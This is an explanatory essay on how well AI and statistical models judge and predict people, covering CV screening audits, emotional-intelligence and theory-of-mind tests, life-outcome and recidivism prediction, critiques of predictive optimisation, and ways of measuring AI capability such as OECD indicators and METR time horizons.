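The format of the question also affects how AI judges people. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the assessment in six formats. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When a model compared two CVs side by side, their order significantly affected its choice. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names that suggested race, ethnicity or Indian caste. Other audits have found bias by race, sex and caste, and differences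 in models and question formats probably explain part of the conflict.

Interview scoring has had far less testing. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rao and colleagues, who changed the names in Indian interview transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or region and found no significant effect on the scores. This is some reassurance about bias from names, but it does not show that the scores identify better candidates. Similarly, the CV audits test whether a model can compare a CV with a job description, not whether it can predict how well the chosen person will do the job.

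### Where language models outscore people

Some strong test results challenge the popular claim that AI is immature at judging people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In others, the test-taker has to choose the best way to calm an upset colleague. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

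Every model beat the human average on every test, and these models are older and weaker than the ones now in use. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions that were about as hard for 467 human participants as the originals. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result for social situations.

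Two features of the comparison favour the models. The answer keys come from experts and theories of emotion, so a high score shows knowledge of what psychologists recommend. Also, two of the five tests ask people what they would think or do, whereas the models, according to the paper, were told to choose the correct option. On one of these two tests, people averaged 56% and random answers would average 50%, which suggests that many people described their habits honestly. The models still lead by about 80% to 60% without those two tests, so they do know a fair amount about emotions.

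Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, known as *theory of mind*, have produced more mixed results. In a typical story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out. To predict that Anna will look in the drawer, a model has to separate what Anna believes from what is true. If Ben texts Anna about the move, the correct answer becomes the shelf, and a model that has only learned the usual pattern will get it wrong.

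Small changes of this kind caused earlier language models to fail, according to the literature review in *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for especially difficult stories. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored only slightly above chance on them. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so the weakness was not permanent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared models that work through a problem before answering with models that do not, and found that altered questions affected the first group less. A failure recorded in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a current model.

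### From written stories to live cases

The writer of a story about a social situation has already done much of the judging for the reader. One question in Schlegel and colleagues' study describes Rachel at a concert. Her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment could last forever. A camera in the concert hall could record her closed eyes but not her wish. The writer has also left out the irrelevant details that an observer would have to ignore, and has supplied a short list of possible answers.

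Models do seem to perform worse on less tidy material. El-Tawil and colleagues tested language models on transcripts of the monologues, and one model scored 0.34 for judging how positive speakers felt and 0.04 for judging how excited they felt. The survey of agentic models reports that even strong models did worse than people in role-played conversations, particularly at recognising false beliefs. None of these studies gave the same models both written tests and live cases, so the size of the drop is unknown.

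Prompt wording also causes problems outside theory of mind. Hallmen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance when the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face. With a different prompt, its weighted kappa rose to 0.43 on the same portraits. A poor prompt can make a capable model look useless, and a developer can make a weak model look better than it is by picking the best of several prompts. Employers should therefore test the exact wording their recruiters will use, along with some variations.

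### What better models can and cannot fix

Some of the failures above are ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a qualification or preferring whichever CV comes first. Newer models make many of these mistakes less often, and future models will probably improve further. Three other causes of failure depend less on the model.

AI can misjudge people and social situations when it lacks context. *Context Reconsidered*, an article on how people perceive emotion, gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams. Her expression takes on a different meaning once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A better model can make fuller use of the scene or conversation it is given, but it cannot recover information it was not given. A platform can easily supply the whole thread along with a disputed comment. To supply as much context about an employee's mood,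 an employer would have to watch that person far more closely, which would do its own harm even if accuracy improved.

Some labels lack *construct validity*, which means they don't measure the quality they are supposed to measure. For example, observers' ratings measure how a person seems, and past hiring decisions measure what recruiters liked. A more powerful model will reproduce such labels more faithfully, so its score can rise without it getting better at the real task.

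The obvious remedy, changing the labels, can be difficult. After El-Tawil and colleagues further trained an audio model on actors' ratings of their own emotions, its score for predicting how positive speakers felt in real monologues fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Barrett and colleagues noted that people's reports of their own feelings are also imperfect, because some people are unaware of an emotion or cannot put it into words.

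**Disagreement about values.** Two moderators may fully understand a post, know who wrote it and why, and still disagree about whether it should stay up. A model could help by estimating how many people in each community would object, but the platform would still have to decide whose objections count. Stricter training would raise the moderators' agreement with each other (measured by kappa), and probably the software's accuracy score too, but it wouldn't make the rule more acceptable to the people whose posts they remove.

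## Predicting what will happen to a person

When a bank forecasts that an applicant will default on a loan, the outcome has not happened yet and may depend on luck. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. If it charges a higher rate to cover the risk, the larger repayments make a default more likely, whereas reading a scan does not change whether it shows a tumour.

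*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for predicting hospital readmissions that scored people with asthma as lower risk. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the score to give them less attention would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well researchers can predict individual lives was a contest held in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.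 They predicted six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a model that predicts the average for everyone:

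R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a small gain. If predicting the average typically misses a child's grade by 0.70 points, a model with an R² of 0.2 still misses by about 0.63.

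The organisers also built a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all recorded at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. Teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a better technique probably would not have helped much.

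### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A better model can shrink only the learning error.

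To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study, favouring children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it. Bella's father died, and she later dropped out of school. Charles's move and the death of Bella's father both happened after the last survey the model could use, which was taken when the children were nine.

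Other information was missing because the survey was too coarse. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In fact, the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. Her predicted average was 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

More questions would capture more of these differences, but they would also make it harder for a model to learn. Even if all 12,942 variables had yes-or-no answers, the possible combinations would far outnumber the people who have ever lived, so a model could not find enough similar families to learn from. The interviews produced no short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. The interviews are weaker evidence about causes, since families explain events with hindsight and some children who lose a parent keep their grades up.

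### Larger datasets and newer models

The Challenge covered only six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But complex models typically improved R² by only 0.01 over a model with one variable. The gap was larger for height, where the simple model used only the child's sex, but adding the child's height at age nine to that model closed nearly all of it.

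These were conventional methods applied to 2,121 families, so more data or newer models might still help. A Dutch contest tested both in 2024. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used official registers covering nearly six million people, and others used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people.

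The contest scored models by *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged people who went on to have a child with the share of people who had a child whom the model had flagged. The best register model scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it flagged had one. A neural network trained on sequences of life events and a language model tuned on written life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method. Beyond about 100,000 records, extra data barely helped.

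The best survey model scored 0.76, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Predictions based on that answer alone scored 0.64. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raised its scores. After an adjustment for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, so survey data on about a thousand people, including their intentions, predicted births about as well as official records on four million.

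The best complex models scored three times as high as a formula using basic facts such as age, education and partnership. This is evidence against Narayanan's 2019 claim that AI is not substantially better than manual scoring, although asking people about their plans closed much of the gap.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which the only factors were age, partnership, intentions, and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model given the first three scored between 0.88 and 0.96 under register conditions. Biological luck therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing information, imperfect methods or kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as meeting a partner.

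Language models have made clearer progress on the order and timing of events. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tuned a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany, cut each test history at a random point and asked for the next event. The model got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. Its lead was smaller for the event alone, at 61.6% to 58.2%. Many events follow a timetable. Military service, for example, ends a set time after it starts. Every test case also had a next event, whereas a lender needs to know whether one particular event will happen at all.

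Outcomes that build up over many years may be easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that forecasts from essays by Britons born in 1958 came close to, or beat, those from genetic data or expert assessment. Schooling has changed since then, so the result may not apply to today's pupils. Still, Narayanan's 2023 view that AI is not getting better at prediction now looks too broad, though it holds up better for single events, such as a job loss.

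### Predicting reoffending

The EU AI Act bans some forms of crime prediction, but American courts have used reoffending scores for decades. The best-known scoring tool is COMPAS, which has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, recruited 400 people online, showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked them to predict who would commit another crime within two years.

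The participants had seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS could draw on 137. According to Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism*, the participants were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS with a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

The comparison with people was less damaging than it sounded. The 67% came from pooling about 20 people's answers for each defendant, and individuals did worse on average. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, some of whom worked for the US court system, made this objection in a published reply. The participants also learned after each answer whether it was correct, whereas a judge may wait years to find out. Lin et al. (2020) reran the experiment and got similar results, but algorithms did better than people when the participants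 received no feedback. The two-variable formula is the more lasting finding, and it suggests that a court gains little accuracy from a long questionnaire, even if some statistical score beats a judge's intuition.

### What a weak score does to 1,000 people

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 will have some outcome, such as dropping out of college, and a score correctly identifies 70% of them and 70% of the 900 who won't.

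| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Cleared | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 people flagged, only 70, or about 21%, will have the outcome. The score classifies 700 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. A rule that cleared everyone would be 90% accurate but would miss everyone who will have the outcome.

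A person flagged by the score is about four and a half times as likely to have the outcome as a person who is cleared. But if the college used each group's rate as its forecast, the R² would be only about 0.06, close to the best results for four of the Challenge outcomes. A score can therefore rank people usefully even when its R² for an uncommon event is low.

The value of that ranking depends on what happens to the 340 students it flags. If the college phones them to offer help, it reaches 70 of the 100 students at risk, whereas 340 random calls would reach about 34. The other 270 calls waste a few minutes each. If the ranking instead predicted crime, and everyone flagged were jailed, 270 people would be jailed for crimes they were not going to commit.

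### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimisation* for software that learns from past cases to predict a person's future, when someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including a loan-pricing system, a tool for screening reports of child mistreatment, and COMPAS. Their 2023 draft gave seven reasons for calling such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them.

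- **The wrong target.** Developers predict what they can measure. Optum, a US health company, used future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, although people with poor access to care may need more than they cost.
- **Unfamiliar populations.** A widely used American pretrial score drew on 1.5 million cases, but violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in some of the places that adopted it. Its thresholds led those courts to detain too many people.
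- **Limits to prediction.** Chance and missing information cap accuracy, as in the Challenge.
- **Unequal errors.** If outcomes are more common in one group than another, some measures of fairness will conflict whatever the developer does.
- **Decisions that don't follow from the forecast.** A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, in which case tutoring won't help.
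- **Weak appeals.** A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data. Proper appeals need staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.
- **Gaming.** A proposed kidney transplant score favoured people expected to live longest after the operation. Patients whose kidneys failed while they were young would have ranked higher, which weakened the incentive to protect them.

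Several of these problems also affect other software. A face recognition system, for example, can be used on a population unlike the one it was trained on, and the people it harms also need a way to appeal. The problems of choosing what to predict and deciding how to act on it are more specific to prediction, because even a perfect forecast of healthcare costs would not show who needs care or what treatment would work. The eight prominent cases reasonably support putting the burden of proof on the developer, though they cannot prove that every use is unjustified.

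### Whether fairness is the right question

The dispute over unequal errors began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Defenders replied that a given score meant much the same risk of re-arrest for both groups. Both statements can be true at the same time.

| | Group A | Group B |
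|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Re-arrested | 480 | 360 |
| Flagged as high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 360 (60% of those flagged) | 120 (60% of those flagged) |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 240 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 46% (240 of 520) | 12.5% (80 of 640) |

In both groups, people who are flagged have a 60% chance of re-arrest, and people who are cleared have a 30% chance. But among people who are not re-arrested, members of Group A are almost four times as likely to have been flagged as members of the other group. As long as the groups' re-arrest rates differ, no adjustment can equalise the false positive rates while keeping the scores equally calibrated, unless the forecasts are perfect.

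Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that this debate focuses on the wrong thing, because a formula's error rates measure little of what an institution does to people. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, a court would still have to justify jailing defendants for crimes they were only predicted to commit. Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave a candidate a much higher score after investigators digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

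He concedes that bias audits have had some good results, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a sex-biased CV screener. An audit can reveal a reason to reject a tool, but passing one is not a reason to adopt it.

### The case for prediction

Courts and colleges make forecasts with or without software. A judge who sets bail is already guessing who will return for trial, so the software's forecast should be compared with the judge's guess. In a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Narayanan quotes, replacing judges' bail decisions with algorithmic predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities also fell in the simulation.

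This simulation is the best argument for prediction in the courts, because it shows that a mediocre forecast can be useful when the existing one is worse. But real judges may overrule a score, and the simulation didn't address how much jail time is worth imposing to prevent a crime. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question in 2022 by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain. A court that accepted this conclusion would jail far fewer people, though it might still use a score to decide whom to release first.

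Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy decisions need only a good forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues replied that they found no such case among the social uses they examined, because the effect of the decision was always uncertain. A forecast is enough in the umbrella example only because we already know that umbrellas work. A college that correctly identifies struggling students still has to know whether its counselling helps them.

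### Testing the decision as well as the forecast

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a prediction system as a change of policy and measuring its effect on people's lives. Its 35 authors include Hammaad Adam, Salganik and all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, so the proposal comes partly from prediction's critics.

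A person's risk is different from the effect of helping that person. Suppose a college can counsel only one of two groups of 100 students. In the first group, 80 students will drop out without help, mostly because they are moving away, and counselling would reduce that to 78. In the second, 40 will drop out without help, and counselling would reduce that to 25. Choosing the group with the higher risk would prevent two dropouts, while choosing the group that counselling helps more would prevent 15.

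An ordinary risk score uses what is known about a person to estimate Y(0), their outcome without the intervention. A decision based on benefit requires the difference between Y(1), their outcome with the intervention, and Y(0). Nobody experiences both outcomes, so researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not receive help, ideally after assigning the help at random. An institution may still choose to help the neediest first, even if others would benefit more, but Liu, Raji and colleagues want it to make that choice openly.

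Old records can show whether a finished system's scores would have predicted past outcomes. To learn whether the scores improve anything, an institution needs to compare the results of using them with the results of what it would otherwise do, such as apply a simple eligibility rule or rely on a caseworker's discretion. It should also count the cost of building and running the system.

Evaluations of programmes that use predictions about individuals have produced mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the data and the extra advising together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts found weak effects or none, and found that information about schools and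 districts could be as useful for targeting help as individual scores. After New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for bail in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67%, but such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, so their own effect is hard to isolate.

Trials also take years, and their results may not hold elsewhere. Staff can ignore a score, as caseworkers largely did in one large job-placement pilot. When places are scarce, helping one person can mean turning another away, so counting only those who received help would exaggerate the benefit. In theoretical work that Liu, Raji and colleagues cite, Juan Carlos Perdomo found that when resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than targeting them better. A college with 20 counselling places for 100 struggling students might therefore do better to pay for more counsellors than for a more accurate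 score.

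## Measuring capability across different tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its score is an average over the questions its makers chose. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare such a score to a high jumper's 85% success rate. Nobody can predict the next jump from that rate without knowing how high the bars were.

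The average also doesn't show which questions a model got wrong. Suppose a test has 80 questions on vocabulary and 20 on planning. A model that gets all the vocabulary right and all the planning wrong scores 80%, and so does a model that gets four in five right on each. An office that wants help organising its diary should choose the second model, but it couldn't tell that from the average.

Combining more tests does not solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into a single scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of that index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

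Researchers need a common measure to compare tasks as different as reading a scan and calming a customer. They have tried stages of development, levels of difficulty and the time a person would take to do the task.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA began developing *technology readiness levels* in the 1970s to judge whether equipment was ready for a space mission. The scale has nine levels. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principle. At level 7, a prototype has worked in its operating environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in service. An assessor uses evidence of where a technology has worked to rate its maturity with a single number.

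An AI system's level makes sense only for a stated use. Face matching at airport gates has been in service for years and could reasonably get a 9, while the same algorithm might get a 6 or 7 on night-time street footage. A language model could be at level 9 for summarising documents and level 3 for scoring job interviews, so it has no overall level. The wider the range of uses someone claims for a system, the lower the level the evidence will support.

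A high level can also mislead. Rite Aid used face recognition for eight years without ever testing its accuracy. When a provider replaces the model inside a product but keeps the product's name, the old track record may no longer apply.

### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *AI Capability Indicators* in June 2025. They compare AI with people on nine abilities, each rated on a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. Experts assign the levels using benchmark results and their own judgement. To be placed at a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of what that level describes.

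The first ratings describe AI as of November 2024. It reached level 3 in vision, language, creativity, and knowledge, learning and memory. It reached level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence.

| Ability | Level | What the best systems could do | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3 | Cope with modest changes in lighting and in the appearance of objects | Large changes, and learning from their own mistakes |
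| Language | 3 (only just) | Understand and produce text in many languages | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Detect emotions from tone and context, and remember earlier encounters | Limited social perception, and no body or sense of identity in language models |

A level on one scale is not equivalent to the same level on another, so these ratings do not by themselves show that AI is better at perception than at dealing with people. The OECD notes that its experts put the steps AI had already achieved at the lower levels, which is partly why every rating is a 2 or a 3. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. The gap between vision at 3 and social interaction at 2 is therefore more like a gap between grades in two school subjects than a difference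 in temperature.

The nine ratings also don't describe any single system. Creativity got a 3 because of AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while language models were typically at level 2. The social rating covers both language models and Sony's robot dog, AIBO. Language models score lower on it partly because they have no body, but they don't need one to assess a CV or a disputed comment.

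The ratings are also old. They date from 2024 and appear to be the only set so far. As of July 2026, the OECD still presented the indicators as a beta version, with a full version to follow. The problem-solving rating is probably the most outdated, because models that reason at length before answering had only just appeared in 2024.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) has since applied the indicators to jobs. It compares AI's capability levels with those an occupation requires and calculates an *AI Capability Gap*. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility.

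Any mistake in the ratings carries over into the gap. If the social rating is too low, AI will seem less capable of jobs that involve dealing with people than it is. Responsibility is a separate issue, because better test results would not make software answerable for a ruling in the way a magistrate is.

### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, replaces the average score with two quantities, the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question. A common version is:

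P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability moves past difficulty.

A model with an ability of 1 would score about 73% on a test of questions with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, because its chance of success on each question is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)). The same model would score about 27% if the questions had a difficulty of 2. With a discrimination of 2, the scores on the easier and harder tests would be about 88% and 12%.

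Researchers know only which systems answered which questions correctly. From those results, they estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit best. They can then compare systems that took different tests, as long as the tests share some questions or some test-takers. The Epoch index relies on a similar technique. The estimates are meaningful only within their scale, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

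The formula also assumes that a single ability score, θ, is enough to predict how a model does on every kind of question. This assumption fails if one model is good with words and bad at planning, and another is the reverse.

### Capability profiles

A *capability profile* gives a system a separate score for each ability. To build one, researchers must know which abilities each question needs, and most benchmarks do not include this information. Prunty and colleagues describe a method, ADeLe, for adding it. Experts write a scale for each ability, describing each level of demand, and a language model uses the scales to label thousands of existing questions. A question about where a character in a story will look for her keys might get a 2 for understanding beliefs, a 1 for language and a 0 for arithmetic.

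Prunty and colleagues built on this method in August 2026 to match AI systems with workplace tasks. They started with 18 abilities and had two language models rate how much each ability was needed for 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks, on scales from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings disagreed too often, and merged the other 16 into eight because many of them tended to be needed together.

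For each ability a question needs, their model subtracts the question's demand from the system's ability to get a margin. Suppose a system has an ability of 4 in language and 2 in planning, and a question demands 1 and 3. The margins are +3 and −1. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the average margin of +1 gives a 73% chance of success, leaving aside a constant that applies to every system. If the weakest ability decides the result, the margin of −1 gives 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes, which gives about 42%.

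They chose that rule by testing the method on simulated systems with known abilities, and it recovered the shape of the systems' ability profiles well. But the simulated answers came from the same equations that the analysis uses, and real systems may combine their abilities differently.

Six real models from Google and OpenAI had similar strengths and weaknesses. On average, the models did best on factual knowledge (5.6), social cognition (4.1) and language (4.0). They did worst on planning actions (2.0), reasoning about how actions and objects produce results (1.2), and keeping track of objects that are out of sight (0.3). The strongest models stood out much more for planning and combining information than for knowledge or language.

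Social cognition ranks near the top here, whereas the OECD put social interaction in its lower group, mainly because the two exercises tested different things. Prunty and colleagues used written questions, and about 92% of those that involved social cognition had a demand of only 1 or 2, while none reached 5. The ranking also depends on how the experts wrote the scales, because a 4 for understanding beliefs is not equivalent to a 4 for memory.

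The researchers surveyed 410 employees in six areas, from warehousing to programming, to find out which abilities their work requires. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability for an activity is an average of the system's abilities, weighted by those points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little. Employees gave weight to knowledge, language and planning in nearly every activity, so the same models kept ranking highest. The exceptions were mostly social activities, such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose to the top of the middle group.

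These scores can help a company decide what to try first, but they are not probabilities of success. The survey measured how important an ability was to the work, not how much of it the work needed. A hotel receptionist and a hostage negotiator might both give 30 points to reading emotions, though a mistake that would annoy a hotel guest could be fatal in a negotiation. The profiles also describe models on their own, whereas a product may add memory or a planning tool that makes up for a weakness.

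### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. People often mistake this for the time an AI can work alone, but a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

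METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The constants α and β come from the model's results, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of t in place of difficulty.

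Suppose α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) is 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. At 80%, the horizon is about 37 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that cannot tolerate failure half the time, but even an 80% success rate is low for most work.

The horizon is an average over tasks that can differ greatly even when they take people the same time. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

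The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

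The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. Before the update, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January version (METR, 2026) had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

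*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

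Equal jumps in the horizon may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed for a curved relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks barely got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

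### How the horizon differs between kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields differ in length but show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can handle a week of programming might manage only minutes of some other kind of work.

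Even within software, real jobs are harder than the tests. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result. AI agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by the automatic check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people made the forecasts by extrapolating from the Epoch index, so the gap is stronger evidence against extending the trend to ordinary work than against METR's measurements.

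Time is a poor measure of difficulty for many perception and social tasks. People recognise a friend in under a second, yet developing software that does it well took decades. A tactful manager may take no longer than a clumsy one to notice that a colleague is upset. Repeating a short task does not make it count as a longer one, because METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so checking a million passport photographs is still a task of a few seconds. No amount of time would let a person reliably forecast which child's father will die, so there is no obvious task length to assign to social prediction.

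### Whether the tests measure the right thing

One threat to a benchmark's construct validity is *contamination*, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems of a certain kind, but has also memorised the answers to 200 of a test's 1,000 questions because they leaked. It will score 60% on the test but only 50% on new problems of the same kind.

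Psychological tests are especially vulnerable to contamination from training data. Prunty and colleagues note that these tests are usually small and that models have probably seen them, or something very similar, in training. METR keeps some of its tasks private and uses only providers that agree not to store them. Researchers can also write new questions or change old ones, as in several of the theory of mind studies.

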